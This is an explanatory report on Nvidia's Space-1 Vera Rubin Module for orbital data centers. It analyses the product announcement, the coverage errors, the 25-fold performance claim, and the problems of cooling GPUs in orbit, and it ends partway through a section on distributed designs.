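# Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module and its push into orbital data centers

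## What Nvidia announced on March 16, 2026

Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's AI computing, announced a set of products for the space industry on March 16, 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, California. The new one was the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module (Space-1), a computer for orbital data centers based on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 platform for data centers on the ground. The set also included two smaller computers for spacecraft, IGX Thor and Jetson Orin, and a graphics processor for processing satellite data on Earth. Nvidia named six companies as users of its hardware: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet Labs, Sophia Space and Starcloud.

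In its press release, *NVIDIA Launches Space Computing, Rocketing AI Into Orbit*, Nvidia (2026) listed IGX Thor, Jetson Orin and the ground processor as available immediately and Space-1 as coming "at a later date". Nvidia also says in the small print that it will offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis". This is standard legal wording, but it fits Space-1, the only one of the four products that was not yet available.

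The three computers for spacecraft differ mainly in size and intended use. Jetson Orin, the smallest, processes data from a spacecraft's cameras, navigation instruments and other sensors as it comes in. IGX Thor does similar work where a failure would be serious, and adds industrial durability and protections such as secure boot, which checks at startup that nobody has tampered with the software. Space-1 is meant for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and other models of similar size. Nvidia claims that Space-1's processor delivers up to 25 times the AI computing of the H100, the company's 2022 data-center chip.

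The announcement includes a ground processor, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, because much satellite data will end up on Earth anyway. Nvidia says existing archives hold hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and claims the RTX processes such imagery up to 100 times faster than older systems. Those systems have no graphics processors, so almost any modern graphics processor would seem fast by comparison.

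### What the computers are for

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. A central processor (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, does fewer at once but handles varied, step-by-step work better. GPUs were first used for video games, which require nearly the same calculation for every dot on the screen. In his GTC keynote, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company made its graphics chips programmable about 25 years ago (Nvidia, 2026, transcript). Five years later, he said, it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for other work, and researchers including Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton found that GPUs sped up deep learning, the method behind today's AI. GPUs suit deep learning because a neural network's calculations are also mostly multiplication and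 addition, repeated billions of times.

Nvidia's announcement was almost entirely about inference, which means running a finished AI model to get an answer, such as whether there is a ship in a picture or what the next word of a reply should be. The 25-fold claim for Space-1 applies only to inference, not to training, which sets a model's internal numbers from huge amounts of data and takes thousands of GPUs several weeks for the largest models. Among the executives Nvidia quoted in the release, only Philip Johnston of Starcloud also mentioned training models in orbit.

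There are two reasons to put a GPU on a satellite. A satellite that photographs the ground can analyze its own pictures and send down the results. This is onboard computing, and the computer supports the camera. An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is to compute, using power from their own solar panels. The work can come from other satellites or from customers on the ground. Nvidia tends not to distinguish the two. Its *Space Computing* product page defines an orbital data center as a satellite that carries powerful GPUs and does its AI work in orbit "instead of sending raw data to Earth". That fits onboard computing, but not a satellite that answers chatbot users' questions, because such a satellite has no raw data of its own to send.

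The distinction matters because the arguments for the two differ. The argument for onboard computing is that the downlink, the radio or laser connection that carries data to the ground, is limited. A satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground) can use it only while a ground station or relay satellite is within reach, and modern sensors collect more data than it can cheaply carry. Chen Su, who heads product marketing for Nvidia's edge AI business, gave an example in Network World's *Nvidia joins push for data centers in space* (2026). Raw images can take hours or days to download, but a satellite that analyzes them itself can just report that a particular bridge is down. Su said this is what customers do with Nvidia's chips in space today, and called it "edge computing", the industry's term for processing data close to where it originates. Payload's *Nvidia Unveils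 New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* also lists faster communications and spacecraft that can maneuver near one another without help from the ground as expected benefits.

The argument for orbital data centers is that electricity is scarce on Earth, while sunlight in orbit is free. The solar panels and the rockets that launch them still cost money. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* says big technology companies became interested in the six months before the announcement because of the promise of limitless, uninterrupted solar power. Google, for example, announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, a long-term plan to spread an AI data center over a tight group of satellites. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers* also cites the strain on Earth's energy resources as background to Nvidia's announcement.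 However, a satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend a third or more of each orbit in Earth's shadow, and only an orbit that follows the line between day and night keeps the panels lit almost all the time.

In March, Nvidia's main argument was about the limits of the downlink. Its release focused on sensors, imagery and real-time processing, with little about relieving power grids. That had changed by December 1, 2026, when Nvidia proposed in its release *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX* that orbital data centers take over inference work from facilities on Earth, which are limited by power and cooling. It also argued that satellites now gather more data than they can analyze onboard, so a larger computer elsewhere in orbit could analyze it for them.

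### Huang's 43 seconds

Huang gave space very little of his keynote. The passage runs from 1:45:40 to 1:46:23 in a presentation of two hours and almost 19 minutes, between a section on designing data centers on the ground and one on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. He opened it by saying that he would spend very little time on the subject. (Space had come up once before. The narration of the opening film includes a mention of Starcloud's first satellite, which carried an H100 into orbit in November 2025.)

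"We're going to space," Huang said, adding that Nvidia chips were already in satellites, where they help with imaging, and that Thor was "radiation approved". He said data centers in space would come in the future and were "obviously very complicated to do". Nvidia was working with partners on a new computer for them, which he called Vera Rubin Space-1, and he said its engineers still had to work out how to cool it.

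The transcript is unreliable on this point. It quotes Huang as saying that in space "there's no connection", which makes no sense as a remark about cooling. Payload and Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) both quote him as saying "no conduction". CNBC left the phrase out, judging by the excerpt in Slashdot's *Nvidia Announces Vera Rubin Space-1 Chip System For Orbital AI Data Centers*. "Conduction" is surely right, since Huang was listing the ways heat can travel. Conduction passes heat between things that touch, and convection carries it off in moving air or liquid. A satellite has nothing around it to touch and no air to blow past it, so it can shed heat only by radiation, the infrared light that any warm surface gives off.

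Huang used the word "radiation" in two senses within those 43 seconds. When he said Thor was "radiation approved", he meant ionizing radiation, the fast charged particles that damage chips or corrupt their data. Mobility Engineering Technology quotes the same phrase, so the transcript is probably accurate there, but Huang did not say who had approved the chip or against what standard.

Another slip in the transcript makes Huang seem to say that the new computer will go out and start data centers in space "now". The word almost certainly begins his next sentence ("Now, of course, in space..."), and Network World quotes the line without it.

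The keynote is therefore much more modest than the release, where Huang declares that space computing "has arrived". Nvidia's live blog from the conference, *NVIDIA GTC 2026: Live Updates on What's Next in AI* (2026), was also modest, describing Space-1 as one of the "future systems" the company was designing to bring AI data centers into orbit. The keynote and the blog are better evidence of the state of Space-1 in March than Huang's slogan in the release. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) called the announcement a preview and noted how little Nvidia had disclosed about the hardware.

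### Which company named which product

Nvidia wrote in the release that the six companies "are using NVIDIA accelerated computing platforms" for missions in orbit and on the ground. This could mean any of the four products, or even a GPU in an office on the ground. The chief executives of five of the companies supplied statements, some of which are more specific.

| Company | Nvidia product the chief executive named | Purpose he described |
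|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Space-1 | AI computing on solar-powered satellites |
| Axiom Space | No statement in the release | – |
| Kepler Communications | Jetson Orin | Managing and routing data across its satellite network |
| Planet Labs | No computer, only Nvidia's "accelerated platform" and its CorrDiff AI models | Turning daily images of Earth into usable findings |
| Sophia Space | Jetson Orin | Computers in orbit on which customers run their own software |
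| Starcloud | None, only Nvidia in general | Orbital data centers for training and inference |

Only Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux named Space-1. He spoke in the present tense, as though the module were already in use, but his company had no satellite to put it in. Two months later, Aetherflux had renamed itself Cowboy Space and raised $275 million, according to Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* (2026). It still planned to use Space-1 and to launch its first satellite later in 2026, on a mission to test beaming power to Earth.

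The table lists only the Nvidia hardware that the chief executives named, and their companies use more than that. None of them named IGX Thor, although Nvidia wrote on its conference blog that day that Planet was adopting it to analyze satellite data in orbit. The table also omits the H100 that Starcloud had flown, because Nvidia mentioned that chip in the release only as a comparison for Space-1.

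### Two errors in the coverage

Some outlets wrongly reported that the six companies were already flying Space-1. Nvidia was not selling the module, and Huang had just told his audience that the company was still working on it. Tom's Hardware wrote in the opening paragraph of *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) that six companies were "understood to have already deployed the platform", but noted in the last paragraph that the module had no release date. TechRadar's *'Space computing, the final frontier, has arrived'* (2026) dropped the ambiguous word "platform" and said that the six had deployed the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module itself. The mistake most likely came from Nvidia's sentence about "platforms", in a release whose most prominent product was Space-1.

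Payload avoided the error, reporting that Space-1 was not yet commercially available and that customers were starting with other Nvidia hardware in the meantime. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) likewise reports that Aetherflux "plans" to use the module. Mobility Engineering Technology made a milder version of the error by counting Aetherflux among the companies already deploying Nvidia computers in active space missions.

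The other error was to treat IGX Thor and Jetson Orin as parts of Space-1. The three are separate machines, built on different generations of Nvidia GPU. Jetson Orin dates from 2022 and uses the Ampere design, IGX Thor uses the later Blackwell, and Space-1 uses Rubin. Nvidia also counts them separately on its *Space Computing* page, where it lists them and the RTX PRO 6000 as "four products". But CNBC, in the report that Slashdot excerpted, wrote that the module "includes the IGX Thor and Jetson Orin". TechRepublic repeated this and credited all three with the 25-fold gain in computing, which Nvidia claims only for the Rubin GPU on Space-1. Reporters probably misread the first bullet point of the release, which lists the three names in a row.

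The two errors are worse together because Kepler does have Jetson Orin computers in orbit, so anyone who believes that Space-1 contains Jetson Orin will conclude that Kepler is flying part of Space-1. Nvidia's later web pages make that belief harder to defend. As of December 2026, its space page, *NVIDIA Space Computing Platform*, no longer lists Space-1 but still lists Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, alongside Kyber Galaxy, the larger system Nvidia announced with SpaceX that month.

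## The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module: what is known and what the 25-fold claim means

Nvidia published no technical specifications for Space-1 when it announced the module in March 2026, and its space page still had none in early November. The company described the general design, a CPU and GPU built closely together with a fast connection between them, and said the module suits spacecraft with tight limits on size, weight and power. In its March release, Nvidia gave only one number for Space-1, claiming that the module's Rubin GPU delivers up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100.

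That leaves out most of what a satellite builder would need. Nvidia has not disclosed the module's GPU count, memory, power draw, weight or price. It has also not said whether the module has shielding against ionizing radiation, or whether anyone has tested it in a particle beam, the usual way to find out how a chip will behave in space. Mobility Engineering Technology called Space-1 "space-qualified", which would imply that it had passed such tests. Nvidia did not use that term for Space-1 in the release, though it had used the term in December when it announced Kyber Galaxy.

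An image shown behind Huang during the keynote gives a weak clue to the number of GPUs. SiliconANGLE noticed that it seemed to show two Vera Rubin chips. Each of these combines two GPUs with one CPU, so the module would have four GPUs and two CPUs, the same as the Vera Rubin NVL4, which Nvidia offers for scientific computing on the ground. SiliconANGLE also guessed that the two chips might work in lockstep, both doing every calculation and comparing results to catch errors from ionizing radiation, which would halve the useful computing. But the image may not be accurate, and Nvidia wrote in the release of "the Rubin GPU on the module", which sounds like only one.

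### The ground version as a stand-in

The ground version of Vera Rubin gives some idea of the missing numbers. Its basic unit, which Nvidia calls a superchip, has two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. The GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic, while the CPU schedules the work and supplies them with data.

Each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of its own fast memory. The CPU has up to 1,500 GB of a slower type that is common in consumer devices. Nvidia's Kyle Aubrey explains in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that a link called NVLink-C2C lets programs treat the two kinds of memory as a single pool, so a GPU that runs out of its own memory can use the CPU's. But the CPU's memory delivers at most 1.2 terabytes a second, and a GPU reads its own memory at least 16 times faster.

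All the figures in the middle column below are for the ground version. Nvidia has not confirmed any of them for Space-1.

| | Vera Rubin on the ground | Space-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 Rubin GPUs and 1 Vera CPU per superchip | Number not disclosed |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | Not disclosed |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 19.2 TB per second | Not disclosed |
| CPU memory | Up to 1,500 GB | Not disclosed |
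| Link between CPU and GPUs | 1.8 TB per second | "High-bandwidth", no figure |
| Link from each GPU to other GPUs | 3 TB per second | Not disclosed |
| Power per GPU | About 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts | Not disclosed |
| Cooling | Liquid, entering at 45°C | Unsolved in March 2026 |

Nvidia has changed even its figures for the ground hardware. In its June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia gave a memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second and a link speed between GPUs of 3.6 TB per second. By October, its product page listed the lower figures shown in the table. The ratings for computing speed stayed the same.

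The power draw is harder to determine because Nvidia omits it from its specification tables. The company assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU in the small print under two performance charts in the datasheet. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put the rating at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. Both figures may be right, since Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists them as two power settings of the same chip.

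A computer also needs power for parts other than its GPUs. Nvidia's documentation lists 227 kilowatts for a full rack of 72 GPUs at the higher setting, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, network chips and everything else in the rack. If Space-1 has four GPUs and runs them as hard as a ground system would, the GPUs alone will draw 7 to 9 kilowatts.

### Where the number 25 comes from

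Nvidia did not show how it calculated the 25-fold figure. On its space page, it claimed only "up to 25x more AI compute per GPU", without naming the H100 or any other baseline.

The 25-fold figure most likely comes from dividing one speed rating by another, but the two ratings are for calculations on numbers of different lengths. A bit is a 0 or 1, so a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 16-bit number 65,536. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can do more calculations with them each second, but each calculation is less exact. Neural networks work surprisingly well despite this. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, which adjusts the few available values to fit that group's range.

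Nvidia rates the Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations per second) for inference in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit calculations, so its fastest format is 8-bit. Nvidia's H100 page lists 3.96 petaflops for that format. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity and halves to 1.98 without it. Dividing 50 by 1.98 gives 25.3.

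Many of the numbers in a neural network are close to zero, and multiplying by them barely changes the result. Sparsity means skipping those multiplications. Both chips can skip two numbers in every group of four, and Nvidia's ratings with sparsity count the skipped calculations as done. This doubles the H100's rated speed and raises Rubin's from 35 petaflops to 50. So Nvidia seems to have counted sparsity for Rubin but not for the H100, while also rating Rubin on numbers with half as many bits.

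Nvidia may instead have used the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers with sparsity, which gives the same result because it is also 1.98 petaflops. The two H100 ratings match because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, just as sparsity does. In that case, both ratings in Nvidia's comparison count sparsity, but the H100's numbers are four times as long.

The 8-bit explanation seems more likely. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia described its progress at the August 2026 processor design conference as a move from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to NVFP4, and then to NVFP4 with sparsity in 2026. Nvidia made a similar comparison in its June datasheet, which claims a tenfold gain for a server with eight Rubin GPUs over the previous generation. The small print shows that only the Rubin server used sparsity.

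Comparing two chips in their fastest formats is reasonable if the answers are equally good. Nvidia said at Hot Chips that most models need no changes to run with sparsity on Rubin, and presented its own measurements showing about the same benchmark results with and without it. Nvidia also showed two nearly identical portraits from an image generator, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Operators get the 50 petaflops only if they switch sparsity on.

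### The same comparison on equal terms

The gain depends heavily on which ratings are compared. The last column below also accounts for power, using the H100's 700-watt maximum and the two power settings reported for Rubin.

| Comparison | Rubin (petaflops) | H100 (petaflops) | Gain per GPU | Gain per watt (Rubin at 2,300 to 1,800 watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity against 8-bit without | 50 | 1.98 | 25 | 7.7 to 9.8 |
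| 4-bit against 8-bit, neither with sparsity | 35 | 1.98 | 18 | 5.4 to 6.9 |
| 4-bit against 8-bit, both with sparsity | 50 | 3.96 | 13 | 3.8 to 4.9 |
| 8-bit on both, without sparsity | 17.5 | 1.98 | 8.8 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| 16-bit on both, without sparsity | 4 | 0.99 | 4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

At equal precision, then, Rubin is about nine times as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers and four times as fast with 16-bit numbers. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation, the basic rating even slipped a little, from 34 trillion calculations per second to 33. (Nvidia gets higher 64-bit speeds out of Rubin for some work by combining many shorter calculations.)

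For a satellite, the gain per watt matters more than the gain per GPU, because every watt requires solar panels to supply it and radiator area to shed it as heat. A Rubin GPU draws about three times as much power as an H100, so even on the terms most favorable to Nvidia, the 25-fold gain per GPU is between 8- and 10-fold per watt. At equal 8-bit precision, the gain per watt is about threefold. The figures for 1,800 watts are probably slightly too high, since Nvidia does not state which power setting its speed ratings assume, and chips usually run slower on less power.

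The main problem with applying the claim to Space-1 is that the 50 petaflops figure is for a liquid-cooled GPU on the ground that can draw about two kilowatts. The division uses no figures specific to space, although Nvidia describes the gain as being for "space-based inferencing". Space-1 will presumably need about as much power to match the ground chip's speed, so if Nvidia has cut the power to suit small satellites, the module will probably fall short of a 25-fold gain.

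Nvidia's datasheet also projects a much smaller gain for an actual language model. The company expects a computer with four Rubin GPUs to run Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, up to eight times as fast as four Grace Hopper chips, whose GPUs are of the same generation as the H100. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for Rubin and 700 for Grace Hopper, so the gain per watt is again about threefold.

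Larger models may benefit more. Nvidia claims that a full Vera Rubin rack produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt as a rack of the previous generation, which was already faster than the H100. But that claim is for 72 closely linked GPUs, and there is no reason to expect the same from a module with one or four GPUs.

### Fitting a language model into memory

A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, also have to be in memory that the GPU can read quickly. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, has a trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the parameters and run it, including on a satellite. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the parameters take up 500 GB, which is more than the 288 GB of memory on one Rubin GPU.

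Two GPUs have 576 GB of memory between them, which is nominally enough but leaves little room to spare. The scale factors in NVFP4 add half a bit per parameter, bringing the model's size to about 560 GB. Engineers also tend to keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, which takes more memory.

The GPUs then need space for the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of a conversation. ServeTheHome reports that typical inputs have grown from 1,000–32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100,000–400,000 as people use models for longer tasks. Aubrey suggests moving some of the cache to the CPU's memory, which works but is slower. A module with four GPUs would run Kimi K2.5 comfortably, but a module with one would have to keep almost half the model in the CPU's memory.

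Smaller models do fit on one GPU. One example is a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which ServeTheHome has often used. In NVFP4 it would take up about 220 GB, leaving more than 60 GB free on a Rubin GPU. The H100 has only 80 GB, so the same model would need three of them.

Memory limits a model's speed as well as its size. To produce a token, the GPU must first read the parameters it uses from memory. Qwen3.5 uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, which is 8.5 GB at 4 bits. At 19.2 TB per second, a Rubin GPU could read that much about 2,250 times a second, which limits a single conversation to about 2,250 tokens a second. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so Rubin's advantage for one user at a time is closer to 6-fold than 25-fold. Rubin's extra calculating speed helps more when it serves many users at once, because it can then use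 each parameter it reads for several of them.

### When Space-1 is due

Nvidia said in its release only that the module would be available "at a later date". Three days later, Network World reported that it would be available in 2027, citing Nvidia's Chen Su. Mobility Engineering Technology wrote that Nvidia expected it "later this year", meaning 2026, but named no source. Su's date is more credible, and by early December 2026 Nvidia had not announced that the module was on sale.

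Nvidia already sells the ground version, so the processors are not holding up the module. In March, the remaining work was to turn them into a computer that works in orbit, including its cooling. Su gave the 2027 date more than eight months before Nvidia's space page replaced Space-1 with Kyber Galaxy, so it is unclear whether that date still stands or whether Nvidia will ever sell a product under the Space-1 name.

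## Cooling a Vera Rubin computer in orbit

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and on the ground that heat ends up in the air. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes how this works for the Rubin generation, whose racks have no fans. A mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze, enters the rack at up to 45°C. It flows through metal blocks called cold plates, which sit directly on the chips, and leaves at about 55°C. According to Nvidia's documentation, a heat exchanger then passes the heat to a second loop of liquid. That loop carries the heat to large outdoor coils, which warm the air around them.

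Cold plates and sealed loops work in a vacuum, but the last step fails in orbit because the coils would have no air to warm. Evaporating water, as older data centers do in cooling towers, would also be impractical. Nvidia says such towers use about 2.6 million gallons of water a year per megawatt. At that rate, a satellite carrying one Vera Rubin rack would lose about six tonnes of water a day.

The vacuum of space is an insulator, like the vacuum between the walls of a thermos flask, so a computer in orbit can shed heat only by radiating it. Huang raised this problem in his keynote.

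### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so each part between the chip and space has to be cooler than the one before it. The heat passes through the chip's packaging into a cold plate. A pumped liquid or a heat pipe carries it to the radiator, where it spreads across the panel and leaves as infrared light. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a model of such satellites from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, writes the chain as a sum:

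chip temperature = radiator temperature + the drops across the packaging, cold plate, liquid loop and radiator panel

These temperature drops are large for a Rubin GPU. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that the GPU's transistors run at 85 to 90°C when the coolant enters at 45°C.

A pumped loop can carry a lot of heat over a long distance. The flow it needs is the heat it carries per second divided by the liquid's specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree) and by the rise in temperature. A rack that gives off 227 kilowatts and warms its coolant by 10 degrees needs 5 to 6 kilograms of liquid a second. Limiting the rise to 5 degrees would help keep the chips cool, but it would double the flow and more than double the pump's power, because faster liquid also meets more resistance.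 The satellite's solar panels have to supply that power, and its radiators have to shed it as heat.

A heat pipe is a sealed tube that moves heat without a pump. A little liquid inside evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cool end, and a wick draws it back. A vapor chamber is a flat version that spreads heat in all directions. Gaalema and colleagues expect theirs to work over up to about a meter, which is enough for a small panel but not for a rack with radiators tens of meters long.

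### How much heat a surface gives off

A warm surface gives off heat radiation according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

power = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero (0°C is 273 K). The surface's emissivity, ε, is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 45°C, or 318 K, one face with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 520 watts per square meter.

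The radiator absorbs heat as well, and only the difference is available for cooling the computer:

waste heat = A × (ε × σ × T⁴ − absorbed sunlight − absorbed sunlight reflected by Earth − absorbed infrared from Earth)

Direct sunlight is potentially the largest of the three. It delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so a white panel that absorbs a fifth of it would take in about 270 watts per square meter when facing the Sun, more than half of what the panel gives off at 45°C. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, which could add as much as 70 watts per square meter to a panel facing the day side from a low orbit.

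Earth's infrared could add about 180 watts to a panel facing straight down. A coating can reflect sunlight and still emit infrared because the two have different wavelengths. But it cannot reflect Earth's infrared in the same way, because a surface that emits well at a given wavelength also absorbs well at that wavelength.

Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun and, if possible, to Earth reduces the heat it absorbs. A panel edge-on to Earth still catches some of the planet's infrared from the side. Gaalema and colleagues put this at 24 watts per square meter at an altitude of 1,000 km and 34 watts per square meter at 600 km.

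Turyshev's base case is less favorable. It assumes that the radiator loses 15% of its output to blockage and imperfect pointing and absorbs a total of 150 watts per square meter. At 350 K (77°C), each square meter gives off 651 watts, leaving about 500 for cooling. In this model, one megawatt of computing produces 1.25 megawatts of heat because the rest of the satellite also needs power. It therefore requires 2,500 square meters of radiator, or one square meter for every 400 watts of computing.

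### What a hotter radiator costs the chips

A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so running it slightly hotter saves a lot of area. Turyshev calculates that going from 350 to 385 K, a rise of 10%, would shrink an ideal radiator by almost a third. The saving is larger when absorbed heat is included, because the absorbed heat stays the same while the output grows.

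The chips' maximum temperature limits how hot the radiator can run. Adding Rubin's drop of 40 to 45 degrees to Turyshev's 77°C radiator gives a chip temperature of about 120°C, but Gaalema and colleagues say Nvidia's chips have to slow down above 105°C. Turyshev also warns that 77°C is already high before adding the drops. A Rubin GPU could use such a radiator at full speed only if better cooling hardware cut the drop to less than 28 degrees. Gaalema and colleagues speculate that 25 degrees may be possible, though it would add complexity and weight.

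Even below the temperature limit, a chip becomes less efficient as it gets warmer. Its transistors leak more current, so designers have to choose types that leak less but need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimated the effect on a Rubin-like GPU. The heat column below is calculated from the Stefan–Boltzmann law with an emissivity of 0.9, and the other figures are theirs.

| Coolant or radiator temperature | Heat given off per face (W/m²) | Chip temperature | Clock speed (GHz) | Energy per token (joules) |
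|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C, vapor chamber | 460 | 40–42°C | 2.60 | 0.204 |
| 45°C, liquid | 523 | 85–90°C | 2.38 | 0.213 |
| 60°C, liquid | 629 | 103–105°C | 2.05 | 0.274 |
| 85°C, liquid | 840 | 105°C, slowed down | 1.35 | 0.322 |

Raising the temperature from 45 to 60°C lets each face give off 20% more heat, but the chip uses 29% more energy per token. For the same number of tokens, the radiator would have to be about 7% larger. With Turyshev's figures for blockage and absorbed heat, the two effects roughly cancel out. In either case, the solar panels would have to grow by 29%, and the satellite would need more GPUs because each one runs slower.

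At 85°C, the radiator would be about a fifth smaller for the same output under Turyshev's conditions. But the satellite would need 50% more power and about 75% more GPUs, so the smaller radiator is probably not worth it.

These figures are uncertain. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated them from Rubin's published operating conditions at 45°C and say that the other temperatures need testing. They also propose a cool radiator, so the result favors their own design. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size could easily be different, and a somewhat smaller penalty would make 60°C the better choice.

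### Radiators for a GPU, a module and a rack

Without a power draw or radiator temperature for Space-1, any estimate has to start from the ground hardware. A Rubin GPU draws 1.8 kilowatts according to Nvidia's datasheet, or 2.3 according to Tom's Hardware, and a full NVL72 rack draws 227 kilowatts. One thirty-sixth of the rack's power, 6.3 kilowatts, covers two GPUs, one CPU and their share of everything else in the rack.

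All the areas below use Turyshev's assumptions, including the extra 25% of power for the rest of the satellite. Only the temperature differs between columns.

| Computer | Power (kW) | Area at 45°C (m²) | Area at 60°C (m²) | Area at 77°C (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU, lower setting | 1.8 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| One Rubin GPU, higher setting | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Two Rubin GPUs and a Vera CPU | 6.3 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
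| NVL72 rack | 227 | 960 | 740 | 570 |

Without blockage, absorbed heat and the satellite's own power use, the rack would need only 434 square meters of radiator at 45°C, less than half the figure in the table. The 77°C column matches Turyshev's 400 watts per square meter, but that temperature is too hot for Rubin with the cooling hardware Nvidia uses on the ground. The 45°C column slightly overstates the area needed, because coolant that enters the rack at 45°C leaves it at 55°C, so the radiator's average temperature would be closer to 50°C.

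These areas are for radiating surface, and a flat panel has two faces, so the panel can be half that size if both faces have a clear view of space. At 60°C, the panel for an NVL72 rack would measure 370 square meters, about 40% more than a tennis court. At Turyshev's figure of 5 kilograms per square meter of radiating surface, it would weigh 3.7 tonnes. If Space-1 has four GPUs, as the image in Huang's keynote suggested, and runs them at the same power as the ground version, it would need a panel of about 4 by 5 meters.

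The International Space Station's main cooling system pumps ammonia through six radiators, each roughly 23 by 3.4 meters, and can shed 70 kilowatts. That is about 150 watts per square meter of panel, counting both faces, whereas Turyshev's base case implies about 1,000.

Much of the gap comes from temperature. The station's cooling system also serves the crew's cabins, so the ammonia starts each loop at about 3°C. A surface that cool gives off only about 300 watts per square meter per face, before subtracting the heat it absorbs. An NVL72 rack and its satellite would produce about four times as much heat as the station's system can handle, but with a radiator at 45°C they would need only about as much panel area as the station already has.

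### Hot spots inside the package

Even with a large enough radiator, parts of the chip may overheat. In *Space-CIM*, Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026) simulated a package like that of the A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-center GPU, which has six stacks of memory beside the processor. They used the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates how heat moves between them.

The simulated radiator could shed 200 watts at 85°C, and the package ran at 195, 200 and 205 watts. In all three runs, even those within the radiator's capacity, the processor became a hot spot and heated the memory next to it. The researchers set the safe limits at 95°C for the processor and 85°C for the memory. Hot memory has to refresh its contents more often, which at 85°C cuts its effective bandwidth to about 73%. Staying within 200 watts required cutting the processor's clock speed by more than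 half.

A GPU in space does not have to run at half speed. An A100 normally draws 400 watts, so a radiator built for 200 watts would slow it down even if the heat spread perfectly. Mugdho and colleagues also assume that a radiator sheds only 100 watts per square meter, which they call conservative. At 85°C, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives about 840 watts per square meter for one face before losses. An A100 needs four square meters of radiator at their rate, but less than one at the 500 watts per square meter in Turyshev's base case.

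The same assumption affects the paper's main result. It proposes replacing GPUs with chips that calculate inside the memory, which spreads the heat evenly and avoids moving data back and forth. In the paper's simulations, these chips do 10 to 40 times as many operations as the GPU under tight cooling limits. But the 40-fold figure is for a one-square-meter radiator that sheds 100 watts, the least power the simulated GPU can run on. The gap narrows with a three-square-meter radiator.

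The finding about hot spots is more useful for Space-1 because Rubin also has stacked memory beside the processor and draws at least four times as much power as an A100. A satellite builder therefore cannot size the cooling from total power alone, and has to check the hottest point of the processor and of the memory separately.

### Spreading the computers out

If the computers sit in one place, the heat has to travel a long way to reach the edge of a large radiator. Two design studies avoid this by giving each small computer its own radiator.

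*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of thousands of small computers hanging from tethers several kilometers long. Each computer has about 2 kilowatts of power, enough for one Rubin GPU at its lower setting and very little else. Small pumps push water through cold plates on the chips and then through thin aluminum tubes in a radiator of about 2 by 3 meters, where sheets of graphite spread the heat. The electronics stay at about 80°C. The water also helps shield them from ionizing radiation, and it does not freeze because the orbit is always in sunlight.

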